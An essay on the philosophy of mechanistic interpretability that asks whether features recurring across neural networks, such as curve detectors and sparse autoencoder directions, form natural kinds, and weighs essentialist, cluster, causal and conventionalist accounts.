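# Are Recurring Features of Neural Networks Natural Kinds?

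## Features, circuits and the claim that they recur

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the internal parts of trained neural networks to explain how they produce their outputs. Researchers have found units that become active when an image contains a curve, and directions in a language model's internal state that raise or lower its tendency to refuse a request. They have also reported that separately trained networks develop similar parts, and some hope to catalogue these parts roughly as chemists catalogue the elements.

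That hope raises a question philosophers have long asked about other sciences, which is whether their categories are natural kinds. A natural kind is a class whose members share properties because of how the world is, so that learning about some members supports conclusions about others. Gold is the standard example. A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample can expect the next to melt at the same temperature. It is an open question whether the recurring parts of neural networks resemble gold in this respect. The definition does not exclude things people made, so the fact that networks are artefacts does not settle the question. Philosophers disagree about what else a class needs to count as natural.

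### Layers, activations and seeds

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of steps called layers. The input might be the pixel values of a photograph. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces every negative value with zero. The resulting list is the layer's activation for that input, and each position in the list is a neuron. In *Position*, a paper on what interpretability evidence can support, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write the input as $a^{(0)} = x$ and each later layer as $a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$. An activation with $d$ entries is also a point in a $d$-dimensional space, called the activation space. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, such as neuron 3 minus 0.5 times neuron 40.

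Training begins from random weights, which a computer generates from a number called the seed, and adjusts them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on a large set of examples. Engineers choose this procedure but not what the network learns from it. Two runs on the same data with different seeds start from different weights and normally finish with different weights, so there is no reason to expect neuron 212 in one network to do the same job as neuron 212 in the other. If both networks nevertheless contain a curve detector somewhere, the particular starting weights cannot be the whole explanation, which is why reports of recurrence attracted attention.

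### What researchers mean by a feature

The parts that are supposed to recur are called features, a word with at least four uses, which Joshi and colleagues list in an appendix. A feature may be a single neuron, or a direction in activation space along which activity varies with some property of interest. It may be an entry in the dictionary of directions that a sparse autoencoder, a kind of auxiliary network, learns from the activations. They call this the dominant current usage. A feature may also be a component of a circuit, which is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. In all four uses, a feature is an internal unit that a researcher can intervene on. Joshi and colleagues attribute the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

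A separate ambiguity affects all of these uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that people also use "feature" for the thing in the world that the internal part stands for, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal part the vehicle of a representation and what it stands for the content. For the question of recurrence, a feature has to be the vehicle, meaning a part of a network's internal activity that researchers take to represent one property of the input or to do one job. Two networks could both represent curves with vehicles that have very little in common.

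Researchers have not settled how much a definition of a feature should require of the vehicle. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that a feature's activation both predict the presence of a concept and causally affect how the model behaves with respect to that concept. Joshi and colleagues count any subspace of a representation as a feature and treat whether it means anything as a separate empirical question.

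An older discussion bears more directly on natural kinds. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions of a feature. The first was any function of the input, which they doubted because "cat" and "car" look like features while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two. The second was a property humans can understand, which they doubted because a model of protein folding might pick out a chemical structure that nobody yet understands. They provisionally settled on the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this definition was slightly circular.

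The circularity is serious here because, if features are defined as whatever large networks reliably form, the claim that features recur is nearly true by definition and no experiment could count against it. The complaint about "cat plus car" also already assumes that some ways of dividing up the input are better than others, which is most of what a believer in natural kinds wants to establish.

### Why single neurons proved poor units

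Neurons were the obvious first candidates for features, and some fit the role well. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay that set the agenda for much later work, describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each most strongly at a different orientation. When the researchers rotated an image that excited one of these neurons, its response faded and the neuron for the next orientation began to respond. They could read a curve-detecting procedure off the weights leading into these neurons, and when they set weights by hand to follow that procedure, the resulting neurons closely matched the originals.

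Other neurons in the same network are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several different things. One responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The researchers generated images that excite this neuron to check whether the three share some subtle property. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with nothing in common. Polysemantic neurons make circuits very hard to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections.

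The essay also described one way such neurons arise. A neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 detects cars by responding to windows above and wheels below. The next layer has no pure car neuron, and the network spreads the signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, so later layers can usually tell them apart. The network has thus stored an extra feature without giving it a neuron of its own. Olah and colleagues named this arrangement superposition.

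Elhage and colleagues reproduced superposition in networks small enough to understand completely. Their toy model compresses a vector $x$ of feature values to a shorter vector $h = Wx$ and is trained to reconstruct $x$ as $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$. In one experiment, the model had five features of differing importance and a two-dimensional hidden space. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, it represented four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent from 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

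Superposition works well only when features are seldom active together. In a regular pentagon, for example, neighbouring feature directions lie 72 degrees apart. Suppose one feature is active, with strength 1, and the others are absent. Reading along a neighbouring direction then gives $\cos 72^{\circ}$, about 0.31, instead of the correct value of zero, and reading along either of the two directions further round gives $\cos 144^{\circ}$, about −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a negative bias $b$ can cancel the 0.31. But if several features are active together, the stray readings add up and no fixed bias will remove them. Superposition works better in spaces with many dimensions, because although an $n$-dimensional space holds only $n$ directions at right angles, the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$.

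*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), an analysis of the same toy model, classifies the outcomes by how the number of features the network represents compares with its width $m$ and the total number $n$ of features in the data. Up to $m$ features fit without overlap. Between $m$ and $n$, the directions overlap and the network still leaves some features out. At $n$, it represents them all. Which case a network falls into depends on its width and its data. If large models behave similarly, two networks of different sizes trained on identical data could represent different sets of features without either set being mistaken.

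It is uncertain whether large models behave similarly. Barez and colleagues still treat superposition in language models as a hypothesis. They cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons for each feature to have its own, so polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of superposition.

Whether or not superposition occurs, there is another reason to look beyond neurons. In some parts of a network, the individual coordinates are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at the input of a language model. If we multiply every embedding by some invertible matrix $M$, and the weights that read them by $M^{-1}$, the model computes exactly what it did before, with completely different coordinates. A claim about coordinate 17 of such a space therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.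 Directions that have a causal role still have it after the change, although their coordinates are different.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions that do not line up with neurons, researchers need some way of finding them. The most widely used tool is the sparse autoencoder. It takes an activation $h$ from one place in a model and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. An encoder $E$ converts $h$ into a list $z$ of coefficients, one for each dictionary entry, and a decoder $D$ adds up the entries in those proportions to rebuild the activation. The dictionary is usually several times longer than the activation, and most coefficients should be zero for any one input. In the standard form that Barez and colleagues give, training minimises

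$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\left[\,\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\,\right], \qquad z = E(h).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_h$ means an average over activations collected from a large body of text. The term $\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2$ is the reconstruction error, measured as the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The term $\lVert z\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and penalizing it pushes most of them to zero. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error. With a larger $\lambda$, the autoencoder uses fewer entries and rebuilds the activation less accurately.

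Counting the non-zero coefficients would express the aim more directly, but a count does not change smoothly as the weights change, and training needs a smooth signal. An autoencoder could lower the substitute penalty without becoming any sparser, by shrinking its coefficients and lengthening its dictionary entries to compensate, so engineers usually fix every entry at length one. The penalty also tends to make coefficients too small even when a feature is plainly present. Some newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest coefficients.

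The objective has two terms, one for accuracy and one for sparsity. Neither depends on what later layers do with the activation or on whether a person could make sense of the entries. Still, many entries are much easier to interpret than neurons, and changing some of them alters a model's behaviour in the expected way. This is evidence in their favour, but, as Joshi and colleagues stress, it does not show that the dictionary is the only good one. Researchers also disagree about how much the dictionary's contents depend on the autoencoder's settings.

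### The universality hypothesis

Olah and colleagues organised their essay around three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that researchers can study them rigorously. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study rigorously. The third, the universality hypothesis, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They compared these claims with the three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong.

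Their evidence for universality came from two kinds of neuron, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors. The latter respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth texture on the other, a pattern that helps reveal an object's edge against a blurred background. They found both kinds in four image classifiers of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network), and reported that some low-level features also appear in models trained on photographs of places rather than on the usual ImageNet. They called this evidence "anecdotal" and said they did not know whether these early visual features were the exception or the rule.

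They also described what better evidence would look like. A neuron that detects fur texture and one that detects dogs' bodies will be active on many of the same images, so a high correlation between neurons in two networks does not show that the neurons do the same thing. Researchers would first have to characterise a feature carefully, then show that the feature itself, rather than a correlate, forms in many models, and finally show that the same pattern of weights connects it to its neighbours. Later work has measured recurrence in several ways, and the results depend a good deal on the measure.

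The meaning of the hypothesis has also shifted. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, distinguish two versions. Under strong universality, the same core features and circuits arise in all networks trained on similar tasks and data with similar techniques. Under weak universality, networks converge on analogous solutions that follow common principles, but the specific features and circuits may vary with the architecture and even the random seed. They found evidence for the weak version only. Barez and colleagues make a slightly different distinction, between convergence on the same algorithm and convergence on the same internal representation, and they too find the stronger claim less well supported.

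Whether features can be catalogued across networks depends on which version of universality holds. If only weak universality holds, networks may share a strategy for solving a task, but the features that carry it out may differ from one network to the next.

### Recurrence, reality and kind membership

Three claims about a feature need different evidence: that it turns up everywhere, that it is really there, and that it is a natural kind. It is easy to mistake evidence for one claim as evidence for the next.

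A feature recurs if matching features appear in separately trained networks. It is real in a given network if that network uses it in its computation. Researchers test this by intervening, for example by suppressing the feature and checking whether the output changes as they predicted. Whether a class of features forms a natural kind depends on whether findings about some members hold for the others.

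A feature can be real without recurring. If a language model's training text contained an odd formatting convention, for example, the model might represent it with a direction that no other model has. Recurrence also doesn't prove that a feature is real, because a method of analysis may tend to produce the same pattern whatever network it is applied to. This worry has some basis, since Joshi and colleagues cite a finding that automatically written descriptions of dictionary features can score well even on random structure. Williams and colleagues question the assumption that every network has one true decomposition into parts. They argue that different decompositions may serve different purposes, as descriptions of cells and of organs do in biology. On their view, two researchers could divide the same network differently and both describe real parts of it.

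Recurrence is not enough to make a class a natural kind. Consider the things people keep in the cupboard under the kitchen sink. Many households independently keep a bottle of bleach, a bucket, some cloths and a bag of other bags there. There is even a common cause, since pipes take up much of the space and few people want to store food beside a drain. The class recurs and its members are real, but learning that the bleach ruins wool tells us nothing about the bucket. The class does support a few weak guesses, such as that the next item is probably cheap and probably inedible, but a chemist can infer far more from a sample of gold.

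Curve detectors could turn out to be a natural kind, like gold, or an arbitrary collection, like the contents of a cupboard. Suppose that every image classifier contains neurons that pass the test for detecting curves. If those neurons have nothing else in common, a researcher who learns that a neuron belongs to the class learns only that it passed the test. The class would be more interesting if its members also shared properties that the test didn't use. Olah and colleagues report candidates for such properties in InceptionV1, where curve detectors receive input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers, and later detectors for circles and spirals use their output. If the same is true in networks that nobody has yet examined, the class supports some of the inferences that a natural kind does.

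### What depends on the answer

Interpretability researchers already extend findings from one model to another, often because they have no choice. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) suggests that universality, if true, might let researchers apply what they learn from small toy models to the largest ones. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examines claims by the AI company Anthropic about dictionary features in its model Claude 3.0 Sonnet. The researchers had no access to that model's internals, so they studied the publicly available Llama 3.1-8B instead. They considered their results indicative of Anthropic's work because they assumed weak universality.

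That assumption may be too weak to justify carrying results from one model to another. They take the distinction between weak and strong versions from Bereska and Gavves, whose weak version allows particular features to vary with architecture and seed. Results about the general behaviour of sparse autoencoders might still carry over. A result about one particular feature in Llama would need something closer to the strong version, or direct evidence that the two models match on that feature.

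A catalogue of features needs even more than transfer between two models. Olah and colleagues imagined that if universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could fill in "a kind of 'periodic table of visual features'" across models. If it was mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. The comparison with chemistry sets a high standard, because chemists used the gaps in the periodic table to predict the properties of elements that nobody had yet isolated. A list of the features seen so far in a dozen classifiers would only record past observations. An entry would be worth consulting only if researchers could use it to predict something true about a network they had not yet examined. Barez and colleagues warn that if only weak universality holds, even a complete understanding of one model may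 fail to generalise to others. In that case, each new family of models would need its own catalogue.

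## What makes a class a natural kind

Philosophers have tried since the nineteenth century to explain why some categories, such as the chemical elements, support predictions about new cases. William Whewell believed that a valid scientific classification identifies kinds that exist in the world, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. John Stuart Mill called them real Kinds. In *Scientific enquiry and natural kinds*, Magnus (2012), following Ian Hacking, traces the phrase "natural kinds" to John Venn, who used it in 1866 when he discussed Mill's view.

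Mill contrasted white things with phosphorus. White things share little beyond their colour and whatever follows from it, while samples of phosphorus share so many properties that a chemist who has recorded a hundred can expect to find more. Mill added that these properties must not be derivable from one another. Charles Sanders Peirce objected that scientists try to account for every property they study. Chemists now know that every phosphorus atom has fifteen protons, and they trace many of the element's other properties to its atomic structure. By Mill's condition, each such success would weaken the case for calling phosphorus a kind, a consequence Magnus finds ridiculous. Later philosophers dropped the condition but kept Mill's observation that members of a kind share far more than the property people use to identify them.

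### Projectibility

Nelson Goodman asked why some categories support predictions when others that fit past observations equally well do not. In his example, a thing is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before 2099, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. People predict that emeralds first dug up in 2100 will be green. If those emeralds were grue, they would be blue, and nobody expects that, even though the evidence for both predictions is the same.

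Whether green or grue seems contrived depends on which words a person starts with. We would define grue as green before a given date and blue afterwards. Someone who had grown up with grue and its counterpart bleen (blue before the date, green afterwards) would have to define green as a mixture of those two, and would think green the contrived one. The logical form of the words therefore can't explain why the inference about green is good and the one about grue is bad. Goodman called predicates like green projectible, meaning that people can extend findings about observed members of the category to unobserved ones.

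A predicate can be projectible without picking out a natural kind. Magnus points out that nobody thinks green things form a kind, and that the kind in Goodman's example is emerald. Goodman also invented the emerose, which is an emerald if someone observes it before a certain date and a rose otherwise. Many green things turn blue, for example when painted, but no emerald turns into a rose. Magnus suspects that this difference is close to what separates kinds from arbitrary collections, and that projectibility alone does not capture it.

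The puzzle applies to features too. Suppose a researcher defined a "curvedog" neuron as one that detects curves in a network trained before 2030, or dogs' heads in a network trained later. Every curve detector found so far is a curvedog neuron, so any evidence that curve detectors recur is also evidence that curvedog neurons do. Nobody would use the curvedog category, but past recurrence does not explain why "curve detector" is a better one.

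W. V. Quine thought that a mature science has no need for kinds. On his account, people begin by grouping things that look alike, scientists replace this surface resemblance with a theoretical one, and eventually they need no notion of similarity at all. Magnus replies that physics hasn't reached that stage even with the electron. The electron's mass is a free parameter in the standard model of particle physics, so physicists have to measure it because they can't derive it from the theory, and they still rely on electrons being alike.

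### Jade

Projectibility comes in degrees, and jade is the usual example of a category that has some of it without being one natural kind. The word covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Someone who finds that a piece of nephrite is a silicate of calcium and magnesium would be wrong to conclude that all jade is. As Magnus notes, some generalisations do cover both minerals. Both are fairly hard, which makes them inedible and good for stone tools, so a toolmaker can ignore the difference between them.

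A class of network features could, like jade, contain two kinds. If image classifiers had two different circuits that each produced neurons tuned to curves, a researcher could safely generalise about which images excite these neurons. But anything she learned about the weights behind one neuron, or about the effect of removing part of its circuit, would hold only for neurons of the same type. "Curve detector" would still be useful as a label, and a study that recorded only what the neurons respond to would not reveal that the label covers two kinds.

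Paul Griffiths proposed grading categories by how well they project instead of dividing them into natural and unnatural. He used two scales. The force of a generalisation is how reliable its predictions are, and its scope is how large a domain it covers. Magnus objects that the two scales can conflict, since one category may support a few very reliable predictions and another many weak ones. Two categories may also support overlapping sets of predictions, so scientists would lose some predictions by giving up either. Griffiths conceded that sometimes neither category is better overall. It still makes sense to ask of any category which findings carry over, how reliably, and to what range of cases.

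### Natural as opposed to arbitrary

Things people make can belong to a natural kind, because "natural" here means that the grouping is not arbitrary. A synthetic diamond comes from a factory, but its carbon atoms form the same lattice as those of a mined diamond, so what a physicist learns about the hardness of one applies to the other. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives round, green things as an example of an arbitrary class. Knowing that something belongs to that class is little help in predicting its other properties.

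Psychologists often contrast natural kinds with artefacts. Susan Gelman argued that artefacts are inherently varied because people can always make cars differently, whereas zebras are much alike. Magnus answers with counterexamples. He learnt to drive in other cars but could still test-drive a Toyota Echo without difficulty. A 1969 Plymouth Valiant left outdoors tends to rust at the fenders before the rest of the body, and anyone who knows this can predict the state of the next one in the junkyard. Breeders shaped dogs by deliberate selection, but biologists classify them by their structure and their relation to wolves. Darmstadtium, element 110, exists on Earth only because physicists made it, and most of its isotopes last less than a second. Its structure and decay still follow from physics, and nobody hesitates to count it as a kind.

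Even a conventional category can be far from arbitrary. Marriage is a conventional status, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that unmarried men in many societies differ from married men in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment. The convention that determines who is married does not set their life expectancy.

Trained networks are therefore eligible. Gelman's point still has some force, because engineers change their designs far more often than zebras change, so a generalisation about today's networks might fail for the next architecture. That failure would narrow the generalisation's scope, as with the Valiant, but it would not show that the features it covers form an arbitrary class.

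### Essences

Philosophers disagree about what makes a class non-arbitrary. Essentialists hold that every natural kind has an essence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* defines an essence as a property or set of properties that is necessary and sufficient for membership because of the nature of the kind. Most essentialists take the essence to be something internal to the members, such as a molecular structure.

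Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam revived the view in the 1970s with an argument about words. People talked about water long before they knew any chemistry, and they may have been wrong about many of its properties. Kripke and Putnam held that they were still talking about H₂O, because the word refers to whatever has the same underlying structure as the familiar samples. But in experiments that Malt published in 1994, adults did not count tea as water, though they believed it was almost entirely H₂O, and did count radiator water, which they believed contained much less. These results are a problem for a theory of the ordinary word, but they leave open whether H₂O is a kind with an essence.

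The better reason for believing in essences is that they explain why properties go together. If one underlying structure causes all the familiar properties of a substance, they don't occur together by accident, and we can safely infer some of them from others. Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, grants that this explanation is so good that people mistake it for the only one possible. He cites Michael Devitt, who asked "what else could it be?" when arguing that an intrinsic and probably largely genetic property must account for the typical traits of a species.

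But biological species appear to have no intrinsic property that could be their essence. An essentialist can reply that species are merely useful conventions. This is hard to disprove because "natural kind" is a technical term, and Lemeire (2018), in *No purely epistemic theory can account for the naturalness of kinds*, observes that philosophers share no prior intuitions about which categories deserve it. But by the same standard, most other categories outside physics and chemistry would not be natural kinds either, including many that support good predictions. Network features would also be poor candidates. Two curve detectors from different training runs normally have different weights, so any essence they share would have to be more abstract, such as a computation that both perform.

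### Homeostatic property clusters

Richard Boyd's account allows exceptions. In a homeostatic property cluster, a set of properties tends to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. The term comes from homeostasis in physiology, the process by which a body keeps its temperature and other conditions steady. In *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, Boyd (1991) makes both the properties and the mechanisms part of the kind's definition. Scientists have to find out which of them count and how much each matters. Sometimes their findings don't settle whether a thing belongs to the kind.

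Boyd's main example is biological species. Members of a species resemble one another, though imperfectly, in anatomy, physiology and behaviour. In sexually reproducing species, interbreeding helps to maintain the resemblance. When one species is splitting into two, some populations fall in between. A definition that assigned each of these populations to one species or the other would hide the fact that they are intermediate, and evolution depends on such intermediates.

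Boyd's account responds to a problem he finds in John Locke. Locke thought that the observable powers of a substance depend on the structure of its tiny parts, and also that people decide what counts as a given substance. Suppose every observed sample of some substance K has a certain power because of its structure. If the boundaries of K are arbitrary, we have no reason to think that the next sample will have a similar structure, and so no reason to expect the same power. Successful prediction therefore requires categories that fit the causal structure of the world. Boyd concludes that a category needs to fit only so far as people use it for prediction and explanation. The definition of "gene" should contain little convention, while that of "fish fork" can be almost entirely conventional. The legal definition of marriage in New York State is partly conventional and partly fitted to causal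 structure.

Hacking objects that people decide which things bear a family resemblance, rather than finding the resemblance in nature. He adds that classifying people changes how they see themselves and behave, so the classifiers partly create the divisions they claim to find. Boyd answers the first point by saying that the properties in his clusters belong together mainly for causal reasons, whatever people decide to call them. He accepts that classifying things can change them, but replies that it does so only through ordinary causes, and that a chemist's choice of theory adds nothing to an atom's powers.

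Boyd's reply also applies to networks. Engineers causally influence which features form by choosing the training data and the architecture, but giving two features the same name has no effect on what either feature does.

### Where one mechanism ends and another begins

Boyd's account requires a fact about which mechanism sustains a cluster. Craver argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that no such fact is independent of human choices, and that convention enters "partly but ineliminably" into deciding which mechanisms define kinds. The same class may look like one kind or several depending on which mechanism a scientist considers.

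Suppose a researcher explains the shared properties of curve detectors by the statistics of photographs, which are full of curved edges. She would put every curve detector trained on photographs into one kind. A colleague might instead explain those properties by the convolutional design of many image classifiers, in which one set of weights scans the whole picture. He would put curve detectors from networks of another design into a second kind. Both explanations could be true, and knowing more about either mechanism would not settle how many kinds there are.

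Craver also objects that the account leads to a regress, which Slater illustrates with liver cells. One person's liver cells share their properties because of mechanisms in that person's body, and another person's liver cells share theirs because of similar mechanisms in the other body. The two people's cells are one kind only if the mechanisms are also one kind. If we say the mechanisms are one kind because the same kind of mechanism explains them, we then have to ask what makes those further mechanisms one kind. If we say instead that the mechanisms consist of the same kinds of parts doing the same kinds of things, we have assumed the notion of a kind that the account was supposed to explain.

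Defenders of Boyd could reply by tying each kind to one particular mechanism, but then a husband and wife would have different kinds of liver cell. They could also hope that the regress ends at parts with essences, such as molecules. Slater allows that this may sometimes happen, though he can't think of a clear example. The role of human interests does not refute Boyd because, as Lemeire points out, he already held that the interests of a science help to determine its kinds. The regress is the harder problem, but it concerns the definition of a kind and need not stop scientists from using the account where they agree about the mechanism. De Canson's *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* applies the account to medicine, where the mechanism is the bodily process behind a disease and the cluster includes its symptoms, response to treatment and prognosis.

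### Kinds as nodes in causal networks

Muhammad Ali Khalidi shares Boyd's emphasis on causes but does not require a mechanism that keeps the cluster of properties stable. *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks* (Khalidi 2018) defines a kind by one or more core causal properties that give rise to derivative ones. The properties of a kind thus form a hierarchy, and the same causal process recurs wherever the core properties appear. In a neutral phosphorus atom, for example, the number of protons determines the number of electrons, which affects how the atoms bond, which affects how the solid behaves.

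This account explains projectibility. If the core causes the other properties, then finding the core in a new case is a reason to expect the rest. The account also explains why jade is not a natural kind. Jadeite and nephrite, the two minerals called jade, are both hard, but their hardness comes from different structures, so no single core causes the properties they share.

Khalidi's account avoids the question of what keeps a cluster in balance, but part of Craver's worry remains, because someone still has to decide which properties to include in a causal network and how finely to describe them. Two curve detectors may share a core when described as adding up evidence from line detectors at matching angles, but not when described by their individual weights. A defender can answer that the causal relations at each level are real whichever level a researcher chooses. That seems right, but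 then the same features could form one kind at a coarse level and several at a fine one.

Marc Ereshefsky and Thomas Reydon raised a different objection to Boyd, which applies equally to Khalidi: some successful scientific categories have nothing to do with causes. Microbiologists commonly group bacteria into species by overall similarity. They place two strains in separate species if a particular RNA sequence differs by more than 3 per cent, look for at least 70 per cent similarity between the genomes, and then compare as many visible traits as they can. They chose these thresholds because the results agree well with groupings by traits, not because any theory of bacteria predicts them. Lemeire replies that microbiologists themselves call this definition pragmatic, and that some of them would welcome a more natural one. The example therefore shows that science needs some categories that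 aren't causal, but not that those categories are natural kinds.

### Clusters that need no mechanism

Slater thinks prediction requires only that the properties in a cluster stay together reliably, for whatever reason, so neither mechanisms nor causal cores are what make a class a natural kind. He argues that a mechanism does not guarantee this stability. The thermostat in his guest room is a homeostatic mechanism, but if the wiring is unreliable, his guests will still be cold. He also argues that a cluster can be stable without a mechanism. *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura* are two species of fruit fly so similar that biologists at first thought them physically identical. They do not interbreed, so interbreeding cannot be what keeps them alike. They have a common ancestry, and little has happened since to make them diverge.

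Slater compares a stable cluster to a clique of five friends. Anyone who sees three of them at the mall can bet that the other two are nearby, however long the group stays. Let $[\varphi]$ stand for having a good many of the properties in a cluster, and let $[\varphi_1]$, $[\varphi_2]$ and so on stand for having various smaller groups of them. The cluster is stable if, for anything $x$ and for many of these smaller groups,

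$$p \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \big(([\varphi_1]x \Rightarrow [\varphi]x) \wedge ([\varphi_2]x \Rightarrow [\varphi]x) \wedge \dots\big).$$

The double arrow means that having the smaller group makes it probable that $x$ has the whole cluster. The boxed arrow means "if $p$ had been the case, this would still have been true". The condition has to hold for every supposition $p$ that is consistent with the laws of nature and relevant to the science, and for one supposition added to another. The correlation must therefore survive changes in the circumstances as well as hold in the cases already observed.

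Many philosophers would find this too weak. A roulette wheel might land on red fifty times in a row, but a gambler who knows the wheel is fair has no reason to bet on red again. Christopher Peacocke used this example to argue that a sound prediction needs some condition that explains why the pattern holds. Hilary Kornblith similarly claimed that, short of divine intervention, induction works only if something in nature binds the properties together.

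Slater answers that the run of reds fails his test, since the slightest change in how the ball was spun would have broken it. Other accidents are robust, and he borrows an example from Marc Lange, who reports a belief among anthropologists that people of entirely Native American descent have blood type O or A, because the small band from which they descend happened to lack the gene for type B. A slightly warmer winter twelve thousand years ago might have made this false, but a doctor can still rely on it, because nothing she might do in the emergency room would change it. Slater's reply works for prediction but is less convincing for explanation, since a doctor who knows only that the properties go together does not know why they do.

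The word "relevant" makes the definition depend partly on human interests. An ecologist doesn't care whether a cluster of properties would survive a million years of selection, but an evolutionary biologist may. Slater accepts that a class can therefore be a kind for one field and not for another. He denies that this makes kinds a matter of opinion, because once a field's interests are settled, its researchers can still be wrong about whether the properties stay together.

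Interpretability researchers can test stability more directly than most scientists, because they can retrain the network with a different seed, training data or model size and check whether the same properties still occur together. A cluster of properties that persisted across seeds but not across architectures would be a kind for someone who studies one family of models, but it would be of little use in a catalogue meant to cover all models.

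### Indispensable categories

Magnus defines natural kinds by their role in inquiry. A category is a natural kind for a domain, or range of phenomena, if it belongs to a classification that lets scientists predict and explain what happens in that domain, and if no classification without it would work as well. Without the second condition, unicorns would count as a kind if someone added them to a successful zoology, because the zoology would still work. The condition also excludes domains in which success is too easy. For example, there are countless ways to classify the things one might do on a free afternoon in San Diego, and many of them would lead to a pleasant afternoon, so none of the categories is a discovery.

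The second condition is very demanding if taken strictly, because scientists can rarely show that no other classification would work. Magnus therefore offers a graded version, in which a category is natural to the extent that scientists do worse without it. He also expects neighbouring sciences to rule out many alternatives, as chemistry limits the categories open to molecular biology. Interpretability has fewer such neighbours, and two dictionaries of directions may reconstruct the same activations about equally well. To show that a direction in one dictionary is indispensable, a researcher would have to compare that dictionary with rival decompositions that lack the direction.

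Lemeire argues that no definition of this sort can be complete. He says a theory of natural kinds must give both a test and a reason why passing it makes a category natural. Magnus's reason is that the world forces the category on us. Lemeire answers with a thought experiment in which humans join a galactic economy that uses gold as money. Only one isotope of gold is both rare enough and stable enough in the energy fields of certain planets, so the traders have to recognise that isotope. The world constrains their choice completely, yet the isotope's usefulness as money does not make it a natural kind. Magnus can insist that only success in prediction and explanation counts, but to say why, he would have to describe what those successes track, such as causes. His theory would then cover what natural kinds are as well as what they are useful for.

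Lemeire does not claim that Magnus's test gives wrong results, and someone who only wants to sort good categories from bad could use it without answering him. His argument is more damaging to looser tests of scientific usefulness, including one that Ereshefsky and Reydon proposed. He points out that if a psychiatric manual replaces "for a long time" with "for over six months", psychiatrists will agree more often on a diagnosis. Specifying five months or seven would also improve agreement, so the improvement is no evidence that the disorder is a real division among patients. Similarly, two laboratories that adopt the same activation threshold will agree more about which neurons count as curve detectors, whatever threshold they pick. A company may also find a dictionary entry indispensable for controlling its chatbot. Neither fact would show that the neurons or the entry belonged to a natural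 kind.

### Conventionalism and doubts about the term

A strict conventionalist holds that there are no natural samenesses and differences for categories to match. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists Goodman among those who deny that there are natural kinds. His grue example suggests a reason for denying them, since whether green or grue looks like the real property depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Conventionalists accept that some categories work better than others, but they deny that these categories work because they correspond to natural kinds.

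They must then explain in some other way why the good categories work. Anjan Chakravartty, whom Slater quotes, observes that properties are not scattered at random but are "systematically 'sociable'". If so, a category that groups sociable properties will predict better than one that doesn't, and its success depends partly on the world. This doesn't settle how many kinds there are or where their boundaries fall. A moderate conventionalist could accept it and still insist that people draw the boundaries.

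Magnus reports that Hacking later recommended giving up the term "natural kind" because philosophers use it in too many ways. Magnus replies that the same is true of most philosophical jargon. A class of features may count as a natural kind on one account but not on another, so there is good reason to say which account one is using.

### What features would have to show

All the philosophers in the table except the conventionalist agree that researchers can infer more about the members of a kind than the test used to identify them showed. They disagree about what else a class needs to be a kind, and therefore about which experiments would be worth running.

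| Account | What a class of network features would have to show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Essentialism (Kripke, Putnam) | A property, or set of properties, that every member has and nothing else has, and that explains the other properties they share | A clear member that lacks the property, or a non-member that has it |
| Homeostatic property clusters (Boyd) | Several properties that tend to occur together, with exceptions allowed, and a mechanism that keeps them together | Unrelated mechanisms behind the same cluster; or, following Craver, no way to count the mechanisms except by researchers' interests |
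| Nodes in causal networks (Khalidi) | One or more core properties that cause the others, so that changing the core changes them | Shared properties that have different causes in different members, as with the hardness of jade |
| Stable property clusters (Slater) | Some of the properties make the rest probable, and continue to do so under relevant changes such as a new seed or new training data | A cluster that breaks up when researchers retrain under one of those changes |
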